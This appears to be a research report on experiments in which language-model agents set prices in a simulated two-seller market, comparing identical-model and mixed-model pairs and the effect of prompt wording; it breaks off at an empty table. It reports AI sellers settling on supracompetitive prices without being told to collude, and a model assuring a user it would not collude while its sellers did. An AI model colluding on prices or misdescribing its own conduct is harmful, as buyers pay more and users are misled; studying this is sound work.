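# Identical-model and mixed-model sellers in language-model pricing experiments

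## The simulated market and how high prices are measured

A language-model pricing experiment simulates a small market in which a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, sets each firm's price. A formula turns the prices into sales and profits, and the models receive the results and set new prices, usually for several hundred rounds. Economists run these simulations because firms have begun to hand pricing to such software. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand platform Xianyu among the early users. In the paper's simulation, two sellers run by GPT-4 settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

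Those two sellers were an identical-model pair, meaning that they were run by separate copies of one language model with no shared memory. In a mixed pair, the sellers run on different models, as two shops might if they bought pricing software from different vendors. To test whether high prices depend on the sellers being alike, researchers need a market simple enough for them to compute what a competitive price would have been.

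### Buyers, sellers and the demand formula

Pricing experiments usually simulate repeated Bertrand competition, in which firms with similar products set prices simultaneously, buyers respond, and the same firms repeat the process. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the standard version for Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how profitable each price is. Those programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds. Later researchers kept the market but replaced the Q-learning programs with language models.

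Buyers in this market can buy from seller 1, buy from seller 2, or buy nothing. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller 1 sells

$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

Economists call this logit demand. Each exponential term measures how attractive one option is, and an option's share of the buyers is its term divided by the sum of all the terms. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 1 in the denominator is the term for buying nothing, which has attractiveness 0 ($e^0 = 1$). Each unit costs the seller 1, so seller 1 earns $(p_1 - 1) \times q_1$. Fish and colleagues added the factor of 100 because they thought a language model would make more sense of 80.4 units than of 0.804. It doesn't change the economics and can be thought of as 100 potential buyers.

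The remaining number, 0.25, is the differentiation parameter, which sets how much buyers care about things other than price. At 0.25, a seller whose price is 0.10 lower than its rival's sells about one and a half times as much. If the parameter were near zero, the cheaper seller would win almost all the buyers, and competition would push the price down to cost. With differentiated products, some buyers stay with the more expensive seller, so even fully competitive sellers keep a margin.

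The language models never receive this formula. Each seller sees both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and has to work out the rest.

### The two benchmark prices

The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives it step by step. A seller's best price satisfies

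$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1 - s}$$

where $s$ is the share of potential buyers that the seller serves. Since $s$ itself depends on the price, the equation needs a numerical solution, which is 1.473 when both sellers charge the same. Each then serves about 47 of the 100 buyers.

The joint-monopoly price is the price one owner of both firms would choose. Its condition replaces $1 - s$ with $1 - 2s$ because that owner keeps the sale when a buyer switches from one product to the other. The solution is 1.925. Any price above 1.473 counts as supracompetitive, regardless of its cause.

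Competition lowers prices from a high starting point when the sellers take turns choosing their best single-round reply to each other's price. If seller 2 charges 1.925, seller 1's best reply is about 1.66. Seller 2's best reply to 1.66 is about 1.55, the best reply to that is about 1.51, then 1.49, and the steps shrink until both charge 1.473. The table gives the sales and profits for some of these price pairs.

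| Seller 1 charges | Seller 2 charges | Seller 1 sells | Seller 2 sells | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| 1.60 | 1.925 | 67.8 | 18.5 | 40.7 | 17.1 |
| 1.60 | 1.60 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| 1.473 | 1.925 | 77.8 | 12.8 | 36.8 | 11.8 |

Each seller earns about 50% more when both charge 1.925 than when both charge 1.473. But if one seller cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.60, its profit rises from 33.75 to 40.7 and its rival's falls to 17.1, which is less than the rival would earn under full competition. If the rival makes the same cut, both earn 27.2. It is also hard for one seller to lead prices back up, because a seller that moves alone from 1.473 to 1.925 sees its profit fall from 22.3 to 11.8.

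In a single round, then, the high price does not hold. Repetition changes this, because a seller's price today can affect what its rival charges tomorrow. Suppose each seller keeps to 1.925 as long as the other does, and returns to 1.473 for good after any cut. The most profitable cut, to about 1.66, brings in roughly 7.4 extra once. It then costs about 11.5 in every later round. Write $\delta$ for the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Holding the high price pays if

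$$7.4 \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \times 11.5$$

which works out at a $\delta$ of about 0.4, the threshold Calvano and colleagues also report. A seller needs only moderate patience, in other words, for the high price to be worth keeping.

This shows that high prices can last between self-interested sellers, but not that they will. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, stress that the theory of repeated games permits long-run outcomes close to the competitive price as well as outcomes close to monopoly, and does not predict which one a particular program will reach. Researchers run experiments to find out.

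### The profit index and the price index

An average price of 1.70 means little to someone who does not have the two benchmarks in mind, so researchers rescale their results. The profit index compares the average profit per seller, $\bar\pi$, with profit at the two benchmarks:

$$\text{profit index} = \frac{\bar\pi - 22.3}{33.75 - 22.3}$$

It is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the joint-monopoly profit. The price index does the same with the average price, $\bar p$:

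$$\text{price index} = \frac{\bar p - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473}$$

Researchers usually compute the averages over the last rounds of a run (one complete simulation of the market), after the sellers have had time to settle.

The price and profit indices agree at 0 and at 1, but can differ considerably elsewhere. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, the price index is 0.5 but the profit index is about 0.71, because profit rises quickly just above the competitive price and levels off near the monopoly price. One study's profit index can therefore differ from another study's price index even when the sellers behaved identically.

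A more serious problem with the profit index is that it can be the same for prices above the monopoly price and prices below the competitive price. If both sellers charge 2.50, which is above the monopoly price, nearly 79 of the 100 buyers buy nothing, each seller earns about 16.0, and the profit index is about -0.55. If both charge 1.33, which is below the competitive price, their profits and the profit index are about the same, but buyers pay little more than half as much. The price index distinguishes the two markets, at about 2.3 for the first and -0.3 for the second.

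A low profit index can be a sign of overpricing, so it is not evidence of competition unless the prices are also considered. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports both the price and profit indices for this reason, and some of its markets did drift above the monopoly price.

Both indices are averages over the sellers, so they can hide unequal profits, which matters particularly for mixed pairs. In the table's market where one seller charges 1.60 and the other 1.925, one earns more than a monopolist's share and the other earns less than it would under competition. The profit index is about 0.58, which could also describe a moderately successful cartel, so the individual profits are needed to interpret such a market.

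The benchmarks also change with the market. With four sellers instead of two, Lee puts the competitive price at 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price at 2.05, so a price of 1.47, which would be competitive between two sellers, is supracompetitive among four. Bichler and colleagues study differentiated products and also a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every buyer. In that market, their price index is 0 at cost and 1 at the highest price allowed, so an index of 0.5 does not mean the same as it does in the standard market.

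### What "algorithmic collusion" means

Much of this literature uses the term "algorithmic collusion", which has a broad and a narrow sense. Fish and colleagues use the broad sense, from a 2024 paper by Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, in which algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes and no human designed them to do so. This report also uses the broad sense, which describes an outcome and leaves open how it came about.

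The narrow sense of collusion includes the mechanism that keeps prices high. Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019) defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. High prices alone do not qualify, since a government price floor, Harrington's own example, would raise prices without collusion. Calvano and colleagues accept this definition and give a good reason for caution about inferring collusion from outcomes. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learning programs that set quantities held back output, which kept prices up. They held back even more when they ignored future profits and had no memory of past moves, conditions under which punishing a rival is pointless or impossible. Those programs may have failed to learn the most profitable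 strategy.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, makes a related distinction between non-competitive prices and collusion, which Hartline says must come from the choices of two or more parties. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "collusion" because of its legal associations.

The legal idea of collusion differs from the economic one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, requires an agreement, which courts have described as a "meeting of minds". On the usual reading, firms that merely watch each other's prices and keep their own high do not break it. Successful cases nearly always include evidence that the firms communicated. Harrington concludes that collusion by programs that choose their own pricing rules is lawful under current doctrine, even when it is collusion in the full economic sense. Sethi (2026) disputes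 this in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that the law tolerates tacit collusion between human managers because of assumptions that do not hold for algorithms.

Two firms using the same model could still reach an agreement through it. In the May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad, speaking as the official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, described two competitors who feed confidential data into one pricing model and follow its recommendations. Glad said that if each understood that its data would shape what the other received, the antitrust analysis would start there. The simulated sellers pool no confidential data, and the only information that passes between them is their prices. A high price index in these experiments is therefore evidence of what the programs do when left alone, but it does not establish whether a firm using them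 would be liable.

### What it means for two sellers to be copies of one model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are fixed in advance by training. The model uses them to compute a probability for each possible next word fragment in a text. The software draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Two copies of a model have the same parameters, so they compute the same probabilities when given the same text. They therefore have the same dispositions, such as a tendency to start with a high price or to follow a rival's price cut.

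Sellers that run on the same model do not share a memory. The software calls the model separately for each seller in each round, and nothing carries over between calls except what the experimenters put in the prompt. In the design of Fish and colleagues, this includes a short note of "plans and insights" that each seller writes for its own use in the next round and that its rival never sees. Fish and colleagues also kept the sellers' exchanges out of the model's later training, so copies could not pass information to each other that way. They did not tell either seller that its competitor was a program, let alone the same program.

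Two copies of a model with identical dispositions can still behave differently because their outputs are sampled at random. Given the same instructions, they can set different prices in the opening round. From then on their sales, profits and notes differ, so their prompts drift apart. One copy may end up as the cheaper seller for the rest of the run. If the same market is run again, the roles may be reversed, or prices may settle somewhere else. In Lee's experiments, this sampling is the only source of variation between repeated runs of the same market.

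The number of rounds is a poor guide to how much evidence a study contains, because each price depends on those before it. A run of 300 rounds therefore counts as one observation, and a study with 20 runs of a given market has 20 independent observations.

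## Four readings of the result and what each predicts for mixed pairs

When two copies of GPT-4 keep prices high, the cause could be something common to language models, the fact that the sellers are copies, something specific to GPT-4, or the way the experimenters set up the market. Experiments that only pair GPT-4 with itself cannot separate these causes. A mixed pair helps because its sellers are not copies, while everything else can stay the same. The natural baseline for a mixed pair is the average of the results its two models get when each is paired with itself. If two copies of model A reach a price index of 0.6 and two copies of model B reach 0.2, the baseline for A against B is 0.4.

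### A general tendency of capable language models

Fish and colleagues ask their sellers to pursue long-run profit, and a price cut today may provoke a rival to retaliate tomorrow. Language models learn a version of this from their training text. On this account, they keep prices up because they treat a price war as a risk to avoid, as an experienced manager would. Fish and colleagues do not know which training documents produce the habit, but they consider it plausible that public writing on antitrust, including papers like their own, contributes to it. If so, the tendency could grow as such writing accumulates.

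They also point to a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which human managers with high cognitive skills favored keeping prices high, while less skilled managers favored undercutting and overestimated what it would earn them. If more competent sellers are less inclined to undercut, better language models should show at least as much restraint.

The sellers see prices, so a seller that avoids cutting its price for fear of retaliation should do so against any rival with the same price history, whether or not that rival is the same model. Mixed pairs should therefore price high too, near the yardstick.

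This prediction goes further than Fish and colleagues, who conclude only that some AI algorithms behave this way. When they tested unlike sellers, they gave two GPT-4 sellers different prompts and did not pair GPT-4 with another model.

### A product of sameness

Sellers that avoid a price war still have to settle on a price. In the standard market, 45 prices in whole cents lie between the competitive and the joint-monopoly price, and if both sellers charged the same one, each would earn more than under competition. The sellers cannot communicate, so they need a focal price, one that both pick because it stands out, as a round number might. Two copies of a model assign the same probability to each opening price, so they are likely to start close together.

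Copies also have an advantage in predicting each other. Whether a price cut is profitable depends on how the rival responds, and a seller that expects its rival to respond as it would itself will be right if the rival is a copy, even if it doesn't know that. Lee proposes this as a hypothesis to test and infers that mixed markets should be less collusive than the average for the models in them. Two different models may start with prices far apart, or one may mistake the other's price experiment for an attack. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that sellers need more patience to sustain a high price when they differ in what they can observe.

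Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, give the case against sameness a mathematical form. In their model, two sellers ask one language model what to charge and follow its advice. Each charges either a high price or a low one, and a parameter $r$, between 1 and 2, sets how rewarding the high price is. At $r = 1.5$, a seller earns:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
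| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

A seller earns 0.5 more ($2 - r$ in general) by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges, yet both sellers earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one.

The language model's built-in tendency toward high prices, $\theta$, is the probability that it is in a high-price mode in a given round. The mode is the same for both sellers. Each seller receives advice that matches the mode with probability $\rho$, the output fidelity. This ranges from 0.5 (the advice is unrelated to the mode) to 1 (the advice always matches). Mismatches occur independently for the two sellers. After every $b$ rounds, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results. Retraining raises $\theta$ if high-price advice has earned more on average than low-price advice, and lowers it if it has earned less.

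Because the advice is correlated, this comparison can favor the high price. When $\theta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.85$, a seller with high-price advice faces a high-priced rival about 75% of the time, and a seller with low-price advice faces a low-priced rival equally often. Sellers earn 2.62 on average with high-price advice and 2.38 with low-price advice, so retraining strengthens the lean toward high prices, even though either seller would have earned more in any single round by charging the low price. At $\rho = 0.70$, the sellers charge the same price only 58% of the time. They then earn 2.37 on average with high-price advice and 2.63 with low-price advice, so retraining weakens the lean.

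The turning point is a critical level of output fidelity:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1 + \sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

At $r = 1.5$, the threshold for $\rho$ is about 0.789. Below this threshold, $\theta$ falls to zero from any starting point and the market becomes competitive. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, and which one the market reaches depends on the starting point. At $\rho = 0.85$, $\theta$ falls to zero if it starts below 0.154 and settles at 0.846 if it starts higher. It doesn't reach 1 because, when nearly all advice is to charge the high price, the rare seller advised to charge the low price almost always faces a high-priced rival and earns 3.5. With perfect fidelity there are no mismatches, and $\theta$ rises to 1 from any starting point above zero.

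The retraining interval matters because a small batch of results is noisy, and a run of bad luck can push the model into the competitive outcome. Cao and Hu simulated these equations without a language model, starting from $\theta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.85$. The high-price outcome occurred in 15% of runs with retraining after every round, in 70% with retraining after every 4 rounds, and in all runs with retraining after every 64. They note two practices that favor the high-price outcome. Major providers release large updates only every 6 to 12 months, and firms usually turn down the randomness of a model's output to get reproducible prices.

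If the sellers use unrelated models, the correlation disappears. Low-price advice then earns $2 - r$ more on average, and retraining drives prices down. The June 2026 revision of Cao and Hu's *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* explicitly predicts that diversifying AI providers pushes the market toward competition. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a separate formal model, in which consumers become worse off as the firms' algorithms become more correlated.

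Cao and Hu's model fits commercial pricing services better than it fits the experiments. Fish and colleagues kept their sellers' exchanges out of training, so $\theta$ could not change. Copies with the same prompt draw their prices independently, so it is unclear what would correspond to the shared mode. Cao and Hu's sellers also ask for advice without giving a history, whereas the experimental sellers see past prices and can react to them. For the simulated markets, the case for sameness therefore depends mainly on the focal-price argument.

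It is also hard to say when two models count as different. Cao and Hu argue that models are similar even across providers, because developers train small models to imitate leading ones, use overlapping text and apply similar standards when they collect human feedback. A mixed pair with high prices could therefore consist of closely related models. Comparing closely related models with distantly related ones would be a fairer test than comparing models by brand.

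### A trait of particular models

Developers train their models differently, and Lee sees no reason to assume that a tendency found in one model holds for the others. The relevant tendencies include a model's opening price, how readily it follows a rival's price cut, and whether it keeps adjusting its price or soon settles on one.

Such traits need not average out. Suppose one model opens high and stops changing its price after a few rounds. Against a model that copies its rival, it could keep the whole market at a high price, perhaps higher than two copiers would reach. Against a persistent undercutter, it would lose its customers or follow the price down. A mixed pair may therefore end up above or below the yardstick, depending on which models are in the market. Lee came to this view after running markets with models from four developers.

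To explain who gains in such markets, Lee draws on the theory of price leadership, in which one firm or group sets a price and the others follow. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models identical firms that sell an identical product. A leading group chooses the price that maximizes its joint profit. The other firms take that price as given and produce as much as is profitable, and the leaders serve the remaining demand. All firms sell at the same price, but only the leaders hold back output to support it, so each follower earns more than each leader.

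The leaders may still have good reason to keep leading. With the example demand and cost curves from d'Aspremont and colleagues, each of four firms earns 0.125 under competition. If three lead, each leader earns 0.145 and the follower earns 0.169. A leader that became a second follower would earn only 0.142, because its switch would lower the price.

The same logic applies to the standard two-seller market, where the products differ and the sellers can charge different prices. If the leader charges 1.925 and the follower 1.90, the leader earns 32.5 and the follower 35.0, both far above the competitive profit of 22.3. The leader remains better off than under competition until the follower's price drops below about 1.71. A mixed pair can therefore sustain high prices while splitting profits unequally, as long as the follower does not undercut by too much.

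Economists do not agree that the leader always earns less. Lee also cites Rotemberg and Saloner's *Collusive Price Leadership* (1990) in support of that pattern, but in their theory the leader earns more. If one firm knows much more about the market, the other prefers to follow it even at a lower profit. The simulated sellers don't differ in what they know, so d'Aspremont and colleagues' theory fits them better, although language models need not behave like either kind of firm.

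Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, shows how far leadership can raise prices when firms only partly understand each other. His firms all know that rivals will at least match a price increase, but not who will go first or how high. Whoever goes first loses sales until the others catch up. That cost puts a limit on how far a firm will lead, even if it is certain that the others will match. In the standard market, a seller stops wanting to lead at the price that solves

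$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1 - (1+\delta)s}$$

where $s$ is again its share of potential buyers and $\delta$ its patience. This gives about 1.71 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.89 at $\delta = 0.9$, both short of the joint-monopoly price of 1.925. Harrington proves more generally that prices end up below the best level that full understanding could sustain. So even if different models understand each other less well than copies do, their prices need not fall to the competitive level.

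The trait reading can explain almost any outcome after the fact by crediting one model with whatever trait the result seems to require. Researchers could test it by measuring traits in identical-model markets and using them to predict outcomes in mixed ones. Lee used only one prompt and each developer's cheapest model, so the traits may depend on that prompt and may not carry over to the next release.

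### An artefact of wording, model generation or run length

The first reason for scepticism is that prices depend on the prompt. Fish and colleagues themselves found that small changes in wording move prices considerably. Neves and Buss, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, ran a similar market in English and Portuguese and concluded that the language influences the outcome. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, published by Tech Policy Press, asks whether collusion is "language-driven" as well as algorithm-driven. If it is, the results of an experiment with one prompt reflect that prompt as much as the model.

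Sceptics also cite null results, runs in which prices end at or near the competitive level. The consultancy Keystone explains these by model quality and run length. It hypothesizes that a smarter model reacts faster to its rival and so reaches the competitive price sooner. Competition brings prices down from the joint-monopoly level in several steps. If a weak model needs a hundred rounds for each step, a 300-round run ends while prices are still falling, and the average price over the last rounds looks like collusion. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one time horizon.

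Keystone predicts that better models will find the competitive price, whereas Fish and colleagues' general-tendency account predicts that they will avoid undercutting because it starts a price war. Theory cannot settle this, since both outcomes are possible in repeated play. But reaching the competitive price is not clearly smarter when the goal is long-run profit.

If every ordinary instruction leads to supracompetitive prices and the wording only changes how high they go, the tendency to price high is real, though its size is uncertain. The sceptical reading, that high prices are an artefact of the prompt, holds only if some ordinary instructions, of the sort a shopkeeper might write, lead to competitive prices. If that reading is right, neither identical-model nor mixed pairs should reliably price high, and any gap between them should shift or vanish when researchers change the wording,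 the model generation or the number of rounds.

| Reading | Identical-model pair | Mixed pair | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | High prices with any capable model | High prices, near the average of the two identical-model pairs | Capable models whose copies price competitively under the same prompt |
| Sameness | High prices | Prices below that average | Distantly related models that price as high together as copies do |
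| Model trait | High or low, depending on the model | Above or below that average, depending on the models | Similar prices whichever models take part, or measured traits that fail to predict mixed markets |
| Artefact | High prices only under some wordings, model generations and run lengths | Equally unreliable | High prices that persist across ordinary wordings, newer models and long runs |

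## How much of the effect comes from the prompt

In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, a GPT-4 seller receives a new prompt every round. The prompt contains the unit cost, the most that any customer would supposedly pay, up to 100 rounds of market data, the seller's own notes and a template for the answer. The opening instruction, or prompt prefix, tells the model what to aim for, and this is the part Fish and colleagues vary. If changing a sentence or two of the prefix brought prices down to the competitive level, the sceptics would have a good case that high prices are an artefact of the wording.

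### The prefixes P1 and P2

Fish and colleagues call their two main prefixes P1 and P2. Both start with the same text, which asks the model to help a user set a price and makes long-run profit the top priority. Both then tell it to explore many pricing strategies. They differ in the rest:

| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| How to explore | No further guidance | Include "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" |
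| What to keep in mind | "your primary goal of maximizing profit" | "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" |
| Closing instruction | "you should not take actions which undermine profitability" | "Only lock in" on a strategy once confident that it is the most profitable |

P1 repeats the profit goal, and P2 mentions that undercutting increases sales volume. Neither includes an instruction to keep prices high or consider the rival's profit.

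Fish and colleagues ran the standard two-seller market 21 times with each prefix, for 300 rounds per run. Both sellers in a run got the same prefix. In two thirds of the runs, they multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 or 10, in case the model treats a price of 15 differently from 1.50. They then converted the results back to the original scale.

Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level under both prefixes, but much higher under P1. If the prefixes made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times (p < 0.00001). Some P1 runs ended above the joint-monopoly price of 1.925. Profits were also higher under P1, and close to the joint-monopoly level, but the evidence for the profit gap is weaker (p < 0.05). This is to be expected, because profit changes little near the monopoly price and falls beyond it.

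Unlike P1, P2 includes the fact that a lower price sells more. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that giving Q-learning programs this kind of information can change prices substantially. To check whether GPT-4 needed to be told, Fish and colleagues set up new sellers with no market history and asked them whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. They answered yes in all 20 trials under each prompt.

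So P2 gives the model no new information, but it may still draw attention to undercutting. The sellers' notes to themselves fit this explanation, since they mention undercutting more often under P2 and avoiding price wars more often under P1.

Prefixes P1 and P2 differ in several phrases, so the result cannot be attributed specifically to the remark about undercutting. Another difference, such as the encouragement to take risks, could have caused it. Fish and colleagues also tested the shared opening text on its own only with a single seller, so it is unclear whether, with two sellers, P1 raises prices, P2 lowers them, or both.

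Fish and colleagues made demand fluctuate slightly and added a one-sentence reminder to each prefix that market conditions keep changing. In 21 runs per prefix, both kinds of seller still priced above the competitive level, and P1 sellers still charged more (p < 0.001).

### Telling sellers to prefer early profit

Harrington, whose definition of collusion requires reward and punishment, suggested a test of that mechanism. The resulting prefix, P3, is the same as P2 except for its goal. P3's goal is to earn as much as possible across many rounds but always to prefer early profit to late profit, whereas P2's top priority is long-run profit.

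In theory, sellers that put less weight on later rounds should charge lower prices, because they lose less from a rival's response to a price cut. In the model of Keppo and colleagues, higher prices take more patience to sustain, so less patient sellers can sustain only lower ones. Feinberg and Husted observed this fall in prices among human subjects in a 1993 laboratory experiment.

With GPT-4, it did not happen. In 12 runs with P3, the average price was 1.685, against 1.689 with P2. The average profit per seller was 28.25, against 28.62. On the profit index, that is

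$$\frac{28.25 - 22.29}{33.75 - 22.29} \approx 0.52 \quad \text{for P3 and} \quad \frac{28.62 - 22.29}{33.75 - 22.29} \approx 0.55 \quad \text{for P2.}$$

The median price and profit are instead slightly higher under P3, so there is no sign of a real difference.

Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future at all, even to play it down, made the model think about it more. P3 sellers do mention price wars in their notes more often than P2 sellers do. But a simpler explanation is that P3 does not specify how strongly to prefer early profit.

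Sustaining the joint-monopoly price requires a $\delta$ of at least about 0.4, but the same calculation gives a threshold of only about 0.17 for a price of 1.69. If both sellers charge 1.69, the most profitable cut is to about 1.57. It brings in roughly 1.5 extra once, and the permanent return to competition then costs about 7.8 in every later round. A seller that valued the next round's profit at only a fifth of this round's could therefore still keep to 1.69. P3 is compatible with valuing it at 99%, so there is no strong theoretical reason to expect prices to fall from the P2 sellers' level. Combining P3 with P1 would have been a harder test, because P1's higher prices require more patience to sustain.

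Stating a numerical discount factor in the prompt has a much clearer effect. Keppo and colleagues did this with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Two sellers with a factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, while two with a factor of 0, which makes future profit worthless, settled at the competitive price of 1.47.

### One seller with each prefix

Competing firms are unlikely to write the same instructions unless they copy them from a common source, so in another 21 runs Fish and colleagues gave P1 to one GPT-4 seller and P2 to the other. They note that one possible source, OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share customized versions of ChatGPT, already offers several for pricing.

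Both sellers' prices and profits were supracompetitive, but the P1 seller charged more (p < 0.05) and the P2 seller earned more (p < 0.0001). A small price difference is enough to produce this pattern. If the P1 seller charged 1.75 and the P2 seller 1.65, they would earn 26.2 and 33.9. Both profits are above the competitive level of 22.3, but the cheaper seller's is almost 30% higher. This split resembles the one in d'Aspremont and colleagues' theory of price leadership, in which the firms that hold prices up earn less than those that follow.

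The P1 seller also charged less than P1 sellers do against each other (p < 0.001). A P1 seller therefore responds to a cheaper rival by lowering its price part of the way toward the rival's, so the prompt doesn't simply fix a high price.

With different prefixes, two copies of the model receive different text even in the opening round, so they lose part of what should help them find a common price. Prices still stayed high, which is some evidence that high prices don't require the sellers to be alike. The evidence is limited because the sellers still share a model and may respond to price changes in similar ways. The P1 seller's lower price isn't evidence that sameness raises prices, because the natural baseline for this pair is halfway between the P1 and P2 results, which is already below what two P1 sellers charge.

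### Telling sellers not to collude

Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether using it to help set prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and the reply was no. The prices that GPT-4 sellers charged in the experiments show that a merchant worried about antitrust law can't rely on that answer.

Keppo and colleagues tested a pricing prompt that told sellers using GPT-5-mini, a fast OpenAI model from 2025, to avoid collusion without explaining how. They made five runs per condition and stopped a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

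Two patient sellers, with a stated discount factor of 0.95, charged 2.31 on average without the instruction, far above the joint-monopoly price. With the instruction they charged 1.04 on average, which is far below the competitive price of 1.473 and barely above the unit cost of 1.

Neither price makes sense for a seller seeking long-run profit. If both charge 2.31, nearly two thirds of potential buyers buy nothing and each seller earns about 23.9, hardly more than under full competition. They would earn 40% more if both charged 1.925. If both charge 1.04, each earns about 2.2, and either could increase its profit to 7.8 in a single round by raising its price to 1.33. An instruction against collusion gives no reason to avoid this increase, because it requires no cooperation from the rival.

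One possible explanation is that GPT-5-mini treats the instruction as a request to charge cost. In the textbook case of identical products, competition pushes prices down to cost, and the prompt states the cost. But Keppo and colleagues also gave the instruction to a pair in which one seller could not see the other's past prices, and that pair settled at 1.44, close to the competitive level. If the instruction meant "charge cost", these sellers should have charged cost too. Perhaps sellers that can see each other's past prices also undercut each other until prices reach cost. Five runs per condition are too few to decide between these explanations.

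GPT-5-mini also priced too low when the prompt didn't mention collusion. Sellers told that future profit was worthless charged 1.05, which is below the competitive price, the best price for such a seller. Adding the anti-collusion instruction lowered the price only slightly, to 1.03. DeepSeek-R1 sellers given the same short-term wording had settled almost exactly on the competitive price.

GPT-5-mini overshoots in both directions, which suggests that it reacts strongly to cues in the prompt and does not work out the most profitable price within the limits it is given. This weakens the case that its high prices reflect skilled collusion, since a competent cartel would have stopped at 1.925. It also means that the size of the effect under one prompt is a poor guide to its size under another. A price of 2.31 still harms buyers, whatever the cause.

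The instruction is flawed as a remedy because a firm would lose nearly all its profit by using it, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that authorities could check whether firms were using it.

### A regulator's warning and a change of language

A milder warning had a smaller effect in a study that used a different model. Garra first repeated the P1 and P2 experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1, another open-weight model, with 21 runs per prefix. P1 again led to higher prices than P2 (p = 0.00006), but prices were lower overall than with GPT-4. Sixteen of the P1 runs ended above the competitive price, compared with only six of the P2 runs, whose average price was below it.

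Garra then told the sellers that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might bring penalties. With seven runs per condition, the average P1 price fell from 1.730 to 1.582, though six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive level of 1.473. The average P2 price rose from 1.398 to 1.453, an increase small enough to be chance. Both averages moved closer to the competitive level, and the gap between the prefixes was no longer statistically significant. For P1, the warning removed more than half of the markup over the competitive price, whereas the anti-collusion instruction had pushed GPT-5-mini's prices almost down to cost. Because both the models and the wording differ, it is impossible to tell which explains the contrast.

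The language of the prompt may matter too. Neves and Bussmann wrote the same instructions in English and Portuguese for pairs of sellers run by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their market uses a simpler demand formula, with a competitive price of 6 and a joint-monopoly price of 8. The table gives each seller's median price.

| Instructions | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 6.80 and 6.20 | 7.10 and 7.00 |
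| The same, plus encouragement to explore | 7.30 and 7.30 | 8.30 and 8.30 |
| The same with encouragement, and the sellers can exchange messages | 6.79 and 6.82 | 4.95 and 5.44 |

The encouragement is a single sentence telling the seller to "actively explore your price to obtain more profit". It raised prices in both languages, and in Portuguese prices rose above the joint-monopoly level. P2 also encourages exploration but produced lower prices than P1, so the word "explore" has no fixed effect. The encouragement sentence pairs it with a reminder of profit, while P2 pairs it with a reminder that low prices sell more.

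Portuguese prices were higher in the first two rows and much lower in the third. In their discussion, Neves and Bussmann describe Portuguese as the higher-priced language when messages are allowed, which contradicts their own figures. They compare representative runs, not averages over many runs. Runs with the same prompt can end at different prices, so part of the apparent language effect may be ordinary variation.

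Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, was also tested in Portuguese. Without the extra sentence, its two sellers had median prices of 7.49 and 7.36. With it, one seller's median fell to 7.01 and the other's rose to 8.90. The cheaper seller earned an average of 4,413 per round and the more expensive one 2,208, whereas each would have earned 3,600 at the joint-monopoly price. Wording alone does not easily explain why two copies of the same model moved their prices in opposite directions.

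The experiment in Tech Policy Press compared combative wording, such as an order to dominate the market, with neutral wording about efficiency. Two Gemini sellers chose how much to produce of two products. Each took over one product after two rounds under the neutral prompt, while under the combative prompt they had partly divided the products after five. Aggressive wording may therefore slow coordination without preventing it. However, each setup ran for only ten rounds, and the article reports no competitive benchmark for comparison.

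### Which wordings remove the effect

The table converts the results from the standard market to the price index. Both sellers have the same instructions in every row.

| Instructions | Model | Runs | Average price | Price index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
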